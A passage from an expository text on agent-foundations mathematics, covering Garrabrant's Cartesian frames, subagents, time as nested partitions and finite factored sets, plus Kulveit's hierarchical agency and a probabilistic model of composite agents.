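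$$(X,\; Y \times Z) \;\longrightarrow\; (X \times Y,\; Z) \;\longrightarrow\; (Y,\; X \times Z)$$

In general, an agent can take the perspective of someone in its environment by forming a joint agent with that person and then leaving the joint agent. This works if and only if each environment state is a pair, made up of the other person's choice and everything else, and every combination of the two is possible.

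Many environments do not split like this. Suppose Yvonne's 1 means going sailing, weather 1 is a storm, and she never sails in a storm. Xavier's environment then has three states: Yvonne ashore in calm weather, Yvonne ashore in a storm, and Yvonne at sea in calm weather. Two choices and two kinds of weather would make four combinations, but Yvonne at sea in a storm is missing.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define internalising through a partition of the environment states, which always exists. Let $K$ be a partition of $E$, and let $E/K$ be the set of choice functions that pick one state from each cell. Internalising the choice of cell gives the frame

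$$\mathrm{Internal}^K(C) = (K \times A,\; E/K,\; \star), \qquad (k, a) \star q = a \cdot q(k)$$

The joint agent picks a cell $k$ and one of the old options $a$. The new environment state $q$ then determines which member of the cell is actual.

In the sailing case, we can sort the three states by what Yvonne does. One cell contains the two states in which she is ashore, and the other contains only the state in which she is at sea. There are two choice functions: either the weather is calm whatever she does, or there is a storm if she stays ashore and calm if she sails. Externalising Xavier's choice leaves this frame for Yvonne:

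| Yvonne | Xavier 0, calm either way | Xavier 0, storm if she stays ashore | Xavier 1, calm either way | Xavier 1, storm if she stays ashore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay ashore | 000 | 001 | 100 | 101 |
| Sail | 010 | 010 | 110 | 110 |

Here Yvonne can prevent a storm by going sailing, which is absurd. To avoid this, we can sort the states by the weather instead, and give the joint agent the choice functions while the environment picks the cell. Garrabrant and colleagues define this variant as well, and write it $\mathrm{Internal}^{/K}$. Yvonne now has a choice only in calm weather, so she has two policies, and externalising Xavier's choice gives a different frame:

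| Yvonne | Xavier 0, calm | Xavier 0, storm | Xavier 1, calm | Xavier 1, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay ashore | 000 | 001 | 100 | 101 |
| Sail if it is calm | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 |

In this frame she observes the weather and does not influence it, as the story requires. Both frames are correctly derived from Xavier's. In his frame, sailing and storms never coincide, but this does not determine whether Yvonne adapts to the weather or the weather adapts to her. So when the environment does not split into factors, the theorist must also know whose choice can depend on whose, which the frame does not specify.

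The same fact matters even in the original example, where the environment does split. If we sort Xavier's four columns by Yvonne's digit and apply the definition, the joint agent faces four choice functions instead of two kinds of weather. Two of the four make the weather depend on her digit. To recover the team's matrix, we have to assume that the weather is independent of her digit and delete those two columns.

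Externalising by partition mirrors this. Given a partition $K$ of the agent's options, one part of the agent picks a cell and the other chooses a function that picks one option from each cell. Either part can remain as the agent while the other moves into the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a team of two, in which one player narrows down what the team might do and the other settles it. An externalisation in the original frame is an internalisation in the dual frame, since transposing the matrix swaps agent and environment.

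### Three definitions of a subagent

Xavier is a subagent of the team. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives three formal definitions of this relation and proves them equivalent.

The currying definition takes its name from a technique in logic and programming for splitting up a function of several arguments. It treats the subagent as a player in a small game that helps to decide what the larger agent does. Xavier's game looks like this:

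| | Yvonne 0 | Yvonne 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Xavier 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

This is a frame too, but its "worlds" are the team's options. In general, let $D = (B, F, \star)$ be the larger agent's frame, and let $M = (A, T, \diamond)$ be a frame whose entries are options in $B$. Here $A$ contains the subagent's options and $T$ the possible choices of the rest of the team. Placing $M$ inside $D$ gives a frame over the original worlds:

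$$D^\circ(M) = (A,\; T \times F,\; \bullet), \qquad a \bullet (t, f) = (a \diamond t) \star f$$

The subagent's option $a$ and the teammates' choice $t$ together produce an option of the team, which then combines with the state $f$ of the team's environment. The agent of a frame $C$ is a subagent of the agent of $D$, written $C \triangleleft D$, if $C$ is equivalent to $D^\circ(M)$ for some $M$. Here $M$ describes the player among her teammates, while $C$ includes teammates, opponents and referee in her environment.

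The covering definition uses morphisms, the pairs of translations used to compare the strength of two agents. $C \triangleleft D$ holds if, for every environment state $e$ of $C$, there are a morphism $(g, h)$ from $C$ to $D$ and a state $f$ of $D$'s environment such that $h(f) = e$. In the example, suppose Yvonne chooses 0. Then $g$ maps Xavier's options 0 and 1 to the team's options (0, 0) and (1, 0), and $h$ maps each kind of weather to the column of Xavier's matrix with that weather and Yvonne's 0. This morphism from Xavier's frame to the team's reaches two of his four columns. The morphism for Yvonne's 1 reaches the other two, so together they cover his environment.

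The two definitions agree because each column of $M$ defines a morphism. Given $M$, fix a choice $t$ of the teammates and let $g(a) = a \diamond t$ and $h(f) = (t, f)$. Then $g(a) \star f = a \bullet (t, f)$, which is the condition for $(g, h)$ to be a morphism. As $t$ and $f$ vary, these morphisms reach every column of $D^\circ(M)$.

Conversely, suppose the morphisms from $C$ to $D$ cover $C$'s environment. Let $T$ be the set of all these morphisms, and define $M$ by $a \diamond (g, h) = g(a)$. The column of $D^\circ(M)$ for the morphism $(g, h)$ and the state $f$ has entries $g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f)$, so it is a copy of column $h(f)$ in $C$. Every column of $C$ appears because the morphisms cover them all. $D^\circ(M)$ and $C$ therefore differ only in duplicate columns, so they are equivalent.

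The remaining definition, the categorical one, is the shortest. Let $\bot$ be the frame of an all-powerful agent, with one column and a row for every world. Then $C \triangleleft D$ if every morphism from $C$ to $\bot$ is a morphism from $C$ to $D$ followed by one from $D$ to $\bot$. A morphism from $C$ to $\bot$ picks out a column of $C$, since $h$ has only one environment state to map, so this definition restates the covering definition.

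An agent can be weaker than another without being its subagent. The umbrella carrier who might be killed by a meteor before birth is weaker than the one who is safe from meteors, because there is a morphism from the first frame to the second. But the first is not a subagent of the second, because one column of the first frame contains the meteor world. The second frame lacks that world, and no choice of teammates could produce it.

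Subagents can be nested. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a personal assistant is a subagent of the sales department and of the whole corporation, but not of the finance department.

### Commitments and teams

The definition also covers someone who makes a commitment. A driver who resolves never to take the country road then has one fewer option but faces the same weather, and is a subagent of the driver before the resolution. Garrabrant calls this kind of subagent additive, because adding options restores the larger agent. He calls a team member a multiplicative subagent, because the team's options are combinations of what its members do. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020), a later part of the same series, contrasts the additive subagent's fewer options with the multiplicative subagent's less refined ones.

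Each relation has a simple form. For $C$ to be an additive subagent of $D$, written $C \triangleleft_+ D$, there must be sets $A \subseteq B$ and $E$ such that, with the same function giving the worlds in both frames,

$$C \simeq (A, E) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D \simeq (B, E)$$

where $\simeq$ means that two frames are equivalent. For $C$ to be a multiplicative subagent of $D$, written $C \triangleleft_\times D$, there must be sets $A$, $T$ and $E$ such that, again with the same function,

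$$C \simeq (A,\; T \times E) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D \simeq (A \times T,\; E)$$

The inner frame $M$ of an additive subagent has a single column, so the subagent alone determines which of the larger agent's options results. For a multiplicative subagent, every option of the larger agent appears somewhere in $M$.

Both kinds of subagent have a counterpart that completes the larger agent. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* calls the rest of the team a "sister" of the football player. The "brother" of someone committed to carrying an umbrella is the version of that person who committed to not carrying one.

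Externalising produces multiplicative subagents, and committing produces additive ones. Committing to a set of options means deleting the rows for all other options. The dual operation, called assuming, deletes columns instead, as in the meteor example.

| Operation | Change to the matrix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | Delete rows | The driver gives up the country road |
| Assuming | Delete columns | No meteor strikes |
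| Externalising | Move part of the choice of row into the columns | Yvonne leaves the team |
| Internalising | Move part of the choice of column into the rows | Yvonne joins Xavier |

The decomposition theorem states that these two kinds account for every subagent. $C \triangleleft D$ holds exactly when there is a frame $D'$ such that

$$C \;\triangleleft_\times\; D' \;\triangleleft_+\; D$$

In other words, the larger agent first makes a commitment, and the subagent is then a member of the committed agent.

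For the proof, suppose $C \triangleleft D$, so that $C \simeq D^\circ(M)$ for some $M$. Let $D'$ be $D$ with every row that does not appear in $M$ deleted. We only deleted rows, so $D' \triangleleft_+ D$. $M$ is also a frame over the options of $D'$, and all of these options appear in it. Placing $M$ inside $D'$ gives the same matrix as placing it inside $D$, because the deleted rows do not appear in $M$. So $C \simeq D'^\circ(M)$, which means $C \triangleleft_\times D'$.

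For the converse, suppose $C \triangleleft_\times D' \triangleleft_+ D$. Both relations are special cases of $\triangleleft$. So by the covering definition, for any column of $C$, some morphism from $C$ to $D'$ carries a column of $D'$ to it, and some morphism from $D'$ to $D$ carries a column of $D$ to that column of $D'$. Their composite is a morphism from $C$ to $D$ that carries a column of $D$ to the given column of $C$, so $C \triangleleft D$.

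As an example of the theorem, suppose Xavier and Yvonne agree never to both choose 1, and Yvonne gives way whenever both want to choose 1.

| | Yvonne wants 0 | Yvonne wants 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Xavier 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The pair (1, 1) is missing, so Xavier is no longer a multiplicative subagent of the original team through this $M$. He is a multiplicative subagent of a team with three options, which is an additive subagent of the original. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* gives the example of a group of children who can play either baseball or football against another group. Once they choose football, Alice the football player is a member of the group committed to football, with options and surroundings that Alice the baseball player would not have. Garrabrant admits that the factorisation may feel less natural in other cases.

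By a second, similar decomposition theorem, there is a morphism from $C$ to $D$ exactly when, apart from duplicates, we can turn $C$ into $D$ by deleting columns and then adding rows. An agent can thus become stronger only by facing fewer possible environments or having more options. Only adding rows makes the old agent a subagent of the new one, which is why the meteor example fails.

### Cake, pie and the whole inside its part

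A subagent is not always smaller than the agent it belongs to. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Alice and Bob must decide between cake and pie. Alice is in charge and can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob.

| Alice | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cake | cake | cake |
| Choose pie | pie | pie |
| Leave it to Bob | cake | pie |

For the team of Alice and Bob, this is all internal deliberation. The team's matrix has two rows, cake and pie, and one column. Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team, with her own matrix as the inner frame, since cake and pie are also the team's options.

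Suppose Alice commits to not delegating. Her third row disappears, and the two columns become duplicates because what Bob would pick no longer matters. Deleting one column leaves the team's matrix. The team is therefore an additive subagent of Alice, while Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team. The two frames are not equivalent, since Alice's has a third row that duplicates neither of the others.

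The circle is easier to understand given that Alice and the team can ensure the same properties, and that the team's frame is Alice's frame without an option she did not need. Garrabrant compares the third row to a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player leaves a choice to chance, except that here Bob takes the place of chance. He conjectures that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when one can be turned into the other by adding and deleting rows of this sort. For infinite frames he found a counterexample, a pair in which repeatedly deleting the top row turns each frame into the other.

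The case also bears on an objection that a commenter with a background in category theory raised on the same post. Category theory already has a standard notion of one object within another, the subobject. By the commenter's calculation, one frame is a subobject of another only if a single morphism sends different options to different options and by itself reaches every environment state of the smaller frame. This is stricter than Garrabrant's relation, which lets many morphisms together cover the environment. The commenter's clearest example is an agent that has options but no environment states. Under Garrabrant's relation, it counts as a subagent of everything because it has no environment states to cover, even though no morphism goes from its frame to a typical frame.

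Under the stricter, standard notion of a subobject, two finite frames that are each within the other differ only in names, so Alice and the team could not each be within the other. But Xavier would not be a subobject of his team either. A single morphism would have to reach all four columns from two kinds of weather, and it can reach at most two. If we ignore duplicates, the relation amounts to deleting rows, so it covers commitments but not teams.

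Garrabrant makes what he calls a philosophical claim, that commitment and membership are best seen as one concept. His main support is that one short definition of "subagent" covers both, which is some evidence. He also mentions that early drafts of the survey on embedded agency used "subagent" in the titles of two of its four parts, the one on passing goals to a successor and the one on keeping subsystems in line. The decomposition theorem is harder to count in the claim's favour, since one could equally read it as showing that "subagent" is a compound of two simpler relations. Still, a single vocabulary is useful for embedded agents, because an agent that is made of parts and changes over time stands in both relations at once.

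### Beliefs, goals and hierarchical agency

When Xavier trades places with Yvonne, he learns what she can do, but not what she wants or expects. If he assigns a probability to each of the four columns of his matrix, he can add the probabilities of columns with the same weather to get a forecast that the team could use. But Yvonne's columns also include his digit, which his probabilities don't cover because he treats it as his to choose. Her matrix doesn't show her preferences either. It contains the same worlds as his, but he may hope that the digits match while she hopes that they differ.

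Garrabrant and colleagues want to use frames to ask whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, judging both by the same standard of rationality. They contrast this with social choice theory, which combines individual preferences over a fixed list of alternatives, whereas a team in their theory can have options that none of its members has. They also want to ask whether a group's values agree with those of its members, and which members' agreement is most important to maintain. Frames alone cannot express these questions, because they contain no values. It is also unclear what to add, because mathematicians are still looking for precise definitions of an agent's goals and beliefs, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*.

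Jan Kulveit, who founded a research group on complex systems at Charles University in Prague, argues that this gap calls for a new mathematical theory of hierarchical agency, meaning agents composed of other agents, such as corporations made of departments or states made of citizens. He made this case in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 podcast interview with Filan. He counts as an agent any system that we can describe briefly and usefully by its aims and beliefs, as when we say that a cat is chasing a mouse. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional stance. Game theory describes how agents on one level deal with each other, such as one company with another, but Kulveit thinks nothing comparable describes how a company deals with its own employees.

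One of Kulveit's examples is a cult, which seems wrong because the whole gains agency at its members' expense. But the members approve of what they are doing, so comparing their preferences with the cult's shows almost perfect agreement and no sign of a problem. Conversely, the parts can take over so much that the whole falls apart. Kulveit counts cancer as a failure of this general sort, in which one part of the body breaks the contract with the others. By contrast, belonging to a family that works well gives its members more power to act.

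In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the language model Claude, Kulveit sets three requirements for a theory of hierarchical agency. Agents on every level must be the same type of mathematical object. The theory must be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels. Its objects must have something like intentions, including intentions about other levels, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

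Existing theories don't fully meet these requirements. Social choice theory starts with agents but ends with something that isn't an agent, such as the result of a vote or a contract. Markets do better because traders and the market affect each other, but Kulveit thinks buying and selling is too narrow a way for the parts of an agent to interact. Cartesian frames meet the first requirement, since a player and a team are both frames, but fail the third. Kulveit told Filan that one cannot use them to write down what it means for a cult to want its members to be more cultish.

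Frames can still express part of what goes wrong in a cult. A member who gives up outside friends, money and the ability to leave has fewer options than before, and is an additive subagent of her earlier self. The matrix shows this loss even if she approves of it, whereas a comparison of preferences would not. The matrix doesn't show that the cult caused the loss on purpose.

Kulveit is interested in the problem because he expects AI systems to face conflicting desires, both within one user and between users, companies and states. He sees no agreed account of how such conflicts should be resolved. He hopes for something like game theory, which gave exact meanings to words people had long used loosely, such as "cooperation" and "threat", and he calls the attempt a moonshot. Filan, however, is unsure whether human minds really consist of subagents. A reviewer of Kulveit's conversation questions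 how important the hierarchy is, but agrees that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent.

The reviewer also sketches a toy model of an answer. For any group of agents, the model first externalises everyone else's decisions, treating them as part of the environment, and takes the members' decisions together as the group's decision. The group has "collective intent" if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make its actual decision the single best one.

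Suppose two agents can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, nothing else affects the outcome, and both flip a coin. Each has intent individually. One may want the results to match and believe that the other would foil any definite choice, so that only flipping offers a chance. But the pair has no collective intent, because together they produce four equally likely outcomes, and whatever utilities we assign to these, choosing the best outcome directly is at least as good as flipping. The reviewer calls the model extremely simplistic.

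Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, take a different route to the same goal. For them, an agent is a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, and its welfare from an outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$, so it prefers the outcomes that it considers likely. Several agents combine into one by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a power $\beta_i$ for that member's weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

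$$P(o) = \frac{1}{N} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where $N$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The composite is again a distribution, so it is the same type of object as its members. A member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under $P$ than under its own $P_i$.

With only two outcomes, two agents with different beliefs cannot both benefit. Suppose they give the first outcome the probabilities $x_1 < x_2$. The composite's probability lies in between. It is higher than $x_1$, which benefits the first agent only if that agent considers the outcome more likely than not ($x_1 > 1/2$). It is also lower than $x_2$, which benefits the second agent only if $x_2 < 1/2$. Both conditions cannot hold, because $x_1 < x_2$.

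With three or more outcomes, the agents can share a favourite. For example, one friend might give a museum visit 80%, the beach 19.9% and the theatre 0.1%, while the other has the same figures with beach and theatre swapped. With equal weights, the composite gives the museum about 96.6%, and each friend's expected welfare rises from about −0.51 to −0.36. Lee and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of agents. They also prove that averaging the probabilities, instead of multiplying them, can never make some members better off without making another worse off.

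Their agents have beliefs and welfare at every level, as Kulveit asks. But because the model derives an agent's welfare from that agent's own probabilities, it cannot describe someone who expects one thing and wants another. It also doesn't separate options from environment states, so it cannot represent what a member could do if the others acted differently.

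## Three digits chosen in turn: time steps and repeated choice functions

In every frame so far, the agent chooses once. Even a policy for a whole year is a single row, and the matrix does not show which part of the policy comes first. To represent successive decisions, Garrabrant uses a game in which two players write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe sees it and chooses the second, and Yosef sees hers and chooses the third. Each finished number is a world, so there are eight worlds, from 000 to 111.

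### Yosef before the first digit

Zoe has four policies: write 0, write 1, copy Yosef's first digit or write its opposite. Yosef chooses a first digit and a rule for the third. Once he has chosen the first digit, only Zoe's digit can vary, so his rule is also one of four: write 0, write 1, copy Zoe's digit or write its opposite. He therefore has 2 × 4 = 8 options, and his environment has four states.

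| Yosef | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe writes the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then opposite | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then opposite | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

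Zoe's digit, the second of the three, is not observable in this frame, even though Yosef sees it before he writes his last one. Suppose he wanted to follow "0, then 0" if Zoe's digit is 0 and "1, then 0" if it is 1. He would have to start with 0 exactly when Zoe goes on to write 0. This is impossible if Zoe writes the opposite of his first digit.

He can condition his third digit on Zoe's, but not his first. The definition of observability applies to the agent's whole choice at once, so it does not capture this difference.

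### Yosef after the first digit

Garrabrant recovers the difference by externalising the first digit, so that the agent is the Yosef who has already written it. The eight options form two cells, the four that start with 0 and the four that start with 1. The new agent's options are the choice functions that pick one old option from each cell, so there are 4 × 4 = 16. Each environment state pairs a cell with one of Zoe's policies, so there are 2 × 4 = 8.

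Half of these eight states are duplicates. In the cell that starts with 0, it makes no difference whether Zoe writes 0 outright or copies Yosef, since the number begins 00 either way. Writing 1 and writing the opposite both lead to 01. The other cell reduces in the same way, to 10 and 11. Four columns remain, one for each way the number can begin, and the sixteen rows are all the ways to make the third digit depend on the first two. Four of the rows are:

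| Yosef's third digit | After 00 | After 01 | After 10 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| Copy the second digit | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| Copy the first digit | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| 1 only after 11 | 000 | 010 | 100 | 111 |

The second digit is now observable, because the sixteen rows contain every combination of entries. For example, Yosef may want to copy the second digit if it is 0 and the first digit if the second is 1, which he can do by choosing the last row in the table.

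Yosef has more options after giving up a choice because he now has to say what he would write after each possible first digit. Before the game, he could also have adopted a rule that covered both first digits, which gives 2 × 16 = 32 policies. But if he starts with 0, his rule for numbers that start with 1 never applies, so many of the 32 rows are duplicates and only eight are distinct.

To find the agent that exists after Zoe writes the second digit, we sort the worlds by their first two digits and put two of Yosef's original options in the same cell if they lead to the same first two digits against each of Zoe's policies. The cells are the same as before, so the frame is too. Yosef decides nothing while Zoe writes, and his sixteen options already cover whatever she does.

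After the third digit, each of the eight original options has its own cell. Only one choice function remains, and the 8 × 4 = 32 environment states reduce to eight, one for each finished number. Yosef has become a bystander, like the one with a single row in the umbrella example.

| Yosef's starting point | Options | Environment states | Controllable properties | Observable properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
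| Before the first digit | 8 | 4 | 162 | 2 |
| After the first digit | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| After the second digit | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| After the third digit | 1 | 8 | 0 | 256 |

The eight worlds have 256 properties. At the start, there are four that Yosef can neither ensure nor prevent: that Zoe's digit is 0, that it is 1, that it matches his first digit, and that it does not. He can ensure or prevent each of another 90, but not both, and he controls the remaining 162. After the first digit is chosen, he controls only properties that his last digit can settle whatever the first two digits are, such as whether it matches Zoe's. The 16 properties he can observe are those that depend only on the first two digits.

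### Ever finer partitions

The same construction works for any agent that acts over time. If worlds are complete histories, each moment partitions them, with two worlds in the same cell if they agree on everything up to that moment. A sequence of times therefore gives a sequence of partitions $T_0, T_1, \dots, T_n$, each finer than the one before, where $T_0$ puts all worlds in one cell and $T_n$ gives each world its own.

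To find the agent that starts at $T_i$, we group two options $a$ and $a'$ together if, for every environment state $e$, the worlds $a \cdot e$ and $a' \cdot e$ lie in the same cell of $T_i$. Let $B_i$ be the set of these groups, and let $A/B_i$ be the set of choice functions that pick one option from each group. Externalising the choice of group gives the frame

$$C_{T_i} = (A/B_i,\; B_i \times E,\; \star), \qquad q \star (b, e) = q(b) \cdot e$$

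A property is observable after time $T_i$ if it is observable in this frame.

Choosing over time then amounts to applying choice functions one after another. Take an earlier time $T_i$ and a later time $T_j$. The later partition is finer, so it splits the groups in $B_i$ into the smaller groups of $B_j$. The earlier agent can therefore make its choice in two steps. A function $y$ picks one small group from each large one, and a function $x$ picks one option from each small group:

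$$q(b) = x(y(b))$$

The later agent chooses only $x$ and finds $y$ already settled. If $X$ and $Y$ are the sets of these functions and $Z = B_i \times E$, then

$$C_{T_j} \simeq (X,\; Y \times Z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_{T_i} \simeq (X \times Y,\; Z)$$

This makes the later Yosef a multiplicative subagent of the earlier one. The earlier Yosef is like a team, and the later Yosef is a player on it whose teammate is the Yosef who wrote the first digit.

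The two-step form also explains why the set of controllable properties can shrink over time but not grow. Suppose the later agent can ensure a property $S$ by choosing $x_0$. Then every entry in row $x_0$ has $S$, whatever $y$ and $z$ are. The earlier agent can choose $x_0$ together with any $y$. Every entry in the resulting row comes from row $x_0$, so the earlier agent can ensure $S$ too. The same argument applies to preventing $S$, and therefore to controlling it.

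Observable properties, by contrast, can be gained over time but not lost. Suppose the earlier agent can observe $S$, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be two options of the later agent. To show that the later agent can also observe $S$, we need an option $q_2$ that has the same result as $q_0$ where $S$ holds and as $q_1$ elsewhere. Take a small group $b$ inside a large group $c$. The earlier agent has an option that picks $q_0(b)$ from $c$ and another that picks $q_1(b)$. Since it can observe $S$, it also has an option that matches the first where $S$ holds and the second elsewhere. Let $q_2(b)$ be what this option picks from $c$.

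For $q_2$ to be a choice function of the later agent, $q_2(b)$ must belong to $b$. In every environment state, $q_2(b)$ leads to the same world as either $q_0(b)$ or $q_1(b)$. Both of these are in $b$, so in each state they lead to the same cell of the later partition, and $q_2(b)$ leads there as well. Repeating this for every small group gives all of $q_2$.

Garrabrant compares the passage of time to a ritual in which the agent sacrifices control over the world in exchange for the ability to condition on it.

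### Telling worlds apart or eliminating them

In this construction, no world is ever removed from the frame. After Yosef writes his first digit, the frame still contains all eight numbers, but which of them he can tell apart has changed. Garrabrant calls this the updateless view of time. In the more familiar, updateful view, an agent eliminates the worlds that its evidence rules out.

Suppose Yosef writes 0. In the updateful view, we delete the four rows that start with 1. The columns for "Zoe writes 0" and "Zoe copies" are now duplicates, as are the other two, so four rows and two columns remain. If Zoe then writes 1, we delete the column in which she writes 0. Merging duplicate rows leaves two rows and one column, containing the worlds 010 and 011. Yosef's last digit reduces these to a single world. Each of Yosef's moves is a commitment, so the later Yosef is an additive subagent of the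 earlier one. Zoe's move is handled by assuming, which removes environment states.

The updateful view requires a separate agent for each course of events (two after the first digit and four after the second), while the updateless view requires only one for each time. Garrabrant considers the updateless view better motivated, but it awkwardly requires a Yosef who has written 0 to choose what he would write after 10 and 11, which can no longer occur. It also assumes a set of fully specified worlds that never become actual, which causes trouble for an agent that is unsure what follows logically from what it knows.

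The agent $C_{T_i}$ starts at $T_i and continues to the end, so the Yosef who exists before the first digit is chosen also chooses the third. To isolate a single time step, we use the function $y$, which is the part of the earlier agent's choice that the later agent no longer makes. In the game, the first time slice of Yosef has two options, 0 and 1. Its environment includes how Zoe and the later Yosef would respond, and has sixteen distinct states. The second slice, during Zoe's move, has one option, and the third has sixteen.

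If we divide Yosef into slices, we lose some of his control. The first slice controls only whether the first digit is 0 or 1, and the third controls the 16 properties in the table. Neither slice can ensure that both of Yosef's digits are 0, but the Yosef who lasts through the whole game can. Garrabrant thinks the agent that lasts from a given time onward is the more natural notion, and this loss is a reason to agree with him.

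### An order put in by hand

So far the theorist has supplied the sequence of partitions. The theorems hold for any sequence in which each partition is finer than the last, whether or not the sequence matches the order of events.

They exclude little, as we can see by pretending that the third digit comes first. We group Yosef's eight options by the third digit they lead to against each of Zoe's policies. The two options that end in "then 0" form one group, the two that end in "then 1" form another, and each of the other four is alone. The agent that starts "after the third digit" has 2 × 2 = 4 choice functions. The four options that are alone in their groups make all eight worlds appear in every one of its rows, so this agent controls nothing. It can observe four properties: the third digit is 0, it is 1, and the two trivial ones.

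Control has fallen from 162 properties to none and observation has risen from two to four, as the theorems require. Yet the order is wrong, because Yosef's last digit may depend on Zoe's, and hers may depend on his first. The theorems describe what happens to an agent along a given order, but we can't use them to test whether the order is right.

Garrabrant came to a similar conclusion himself, writing in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture a meaningful notion of time. His replacement starts with the question of which independent facts determine a given fact.

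### "Before" as inclusion of factors

A factorisation of a set of worlds is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one cell from each factor always leaves exactly one world. Each factor must have more than one cell. The factors work like coordinates, in that their values can vary freely and together identify the world.

Given a factorisation, every fact has a smallest set of factors that determines it. Garrabrant calls this set the fact's history. To avoid confusion with the histories that make up worlds, we can call them its determining factors and write $h(X)$. Then

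$$X \text{ is before } Y \quad \text{if} \quad h(X) \subseteq h(Y)$$

$X$ is strictly before $Y$ if $h(Y)$ contains every factor in $h(X)$ and at least one more. If $h(X)$ and $h(Y)$ share no factors, then $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal, the counterpart of independent.

The smallest interesting case has four worlds made of two bits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Besides the first bit and the second bit, there is the fact of whether the two match. The set has exactly four factorisations. One has a single factor with each world in its own cell, and the other three each use two of the three facts. Two of these rivals give different orders in time:

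| Fact | Determining factors if the factors are the two bits | Determining factors if the factors are the first bit and the match |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | first bit | first bit |
| Second bit | second bit | first bit, match |
| Whether they match | first bit, second bit | match |

If the two bits are the factors, neither comes before the other, and both come before the match. If the first bit and the match are the factors, both come before the second bit. The four worlds alone give no reason to prefer either factorisation, just as they gave none to prefer any of their fifteen partitions.

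We can use probabilities to choose between them. Suppose the first bit is 1 in 30% of cases, and the second bit matches it in 90% of cases, whatever the first bit is. The probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are then 63%, 7%, 3% and 27%. The first bit is independent of the match by construction. The second bit is not, because the bits match about 95% of the time when it is 0 and about 79% of the time when it is 1. The two bits also depend on each other. So the independent facts are the first bit and the match, as in the right-hand column.

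The conclusion that the first bit comes before the second does not rest on having picked a convenient model. Let $X$ be the first bit, $Y$ the second and $V$ the match, and suppose that $X$ and $V$ are orthogonal. Anyone who knows $Y$ and $V$ can work out $X$, so

$$h(X) \subseteq h(Y) \cup h(V)$$

Since $h(X)$ shares no factors with $h(V)$, all of $h(X)$ lies in $h(Y)$, so $X$ is before $Y$. By the same argument with $X$ and $V$ exchanged, $h(V)$ also lies in $h(Y)$. If $V$ can vary, $h(V)$ contains at least one factor, which is in $h(Y)$ but not in $h(X)$. So $X$ is strictly before $Y$ in every factored model in which $X$ and $V$ are orthogonal, including models with hidden factors that the four worlds do not record.

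Garrabrant also reads the result as a claim about which concepts are more basic, so "before" need not refer to time. He adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. One could instead call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Colour and number are then the factors, and whether the symbol is bleen comes after both, even though the symbol never changes.

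### The digits again

The construction for Yosef's game already contains three factors: his choice of first digit, Zoe's policy and his rule for the last digit. They have 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 combinations, many of which produce the same finished number, as Garrabrant's theory allows. The first digit depends only on the first factor, the second digit on the first two, and the third digit on all three. So the digits come strictly one after another, and the false order that starts with the third digit fails the definition.

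A different choice of factors would give a different answer. The eight numbers have 1,681 factorisations, and one of them takes the three digits themselves as factors, in which case no digit is before any other. One can therefore still object that the order was put in by hand, through the choice of factors. Garrabrant answers this objection with statistics, using an example that involves the same eight numbers.

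Suppose we watch many games without knowing who moves when. Yosef's first digit is 1 in 30% of them, Zoe's digit matches it in 90%, and his last digit matches hers in 80%, whatever the first digit was. The first digit is independent of whether the first two digits match. Both help us predict the third digit, but only when we don't know the second. The third digit still varies when we know the second. Garrabrant proves from relations of this kind that the first digit is strictly before the second, and the second strictly before the third, in every model that fits them.

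One such model has 12 elements. Its factors are the first digit, whether the second digit matches the first, and a three-valued factor that sets the last digit to 0, sets it to 1, or copies the second digit. With our percentages, these three values would occur in 20%, 20% and 60% of games, respectively.

The inference works only if Yosef ignores his first digit when he chooses his last. If his choice can depend on both earlier digits in any way, finished games may show no independence from which to infer the order. Players who choose the digits from first to third could then produce any probability distribution over the eight numbers, and so could players who choose them in reverse. So statistics can correct a false order in some worlds, but in others we can only get the order by knowing who could respond to whom.

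### Factored space models

The most recent version of the theory starts from a product of sets instead of a collection of partitions. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) present it as an alternative to the causal diagrams that Pearl made standard. In those diagrams, arrows lead from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and readers can tell from the arrows which variables should be independent.

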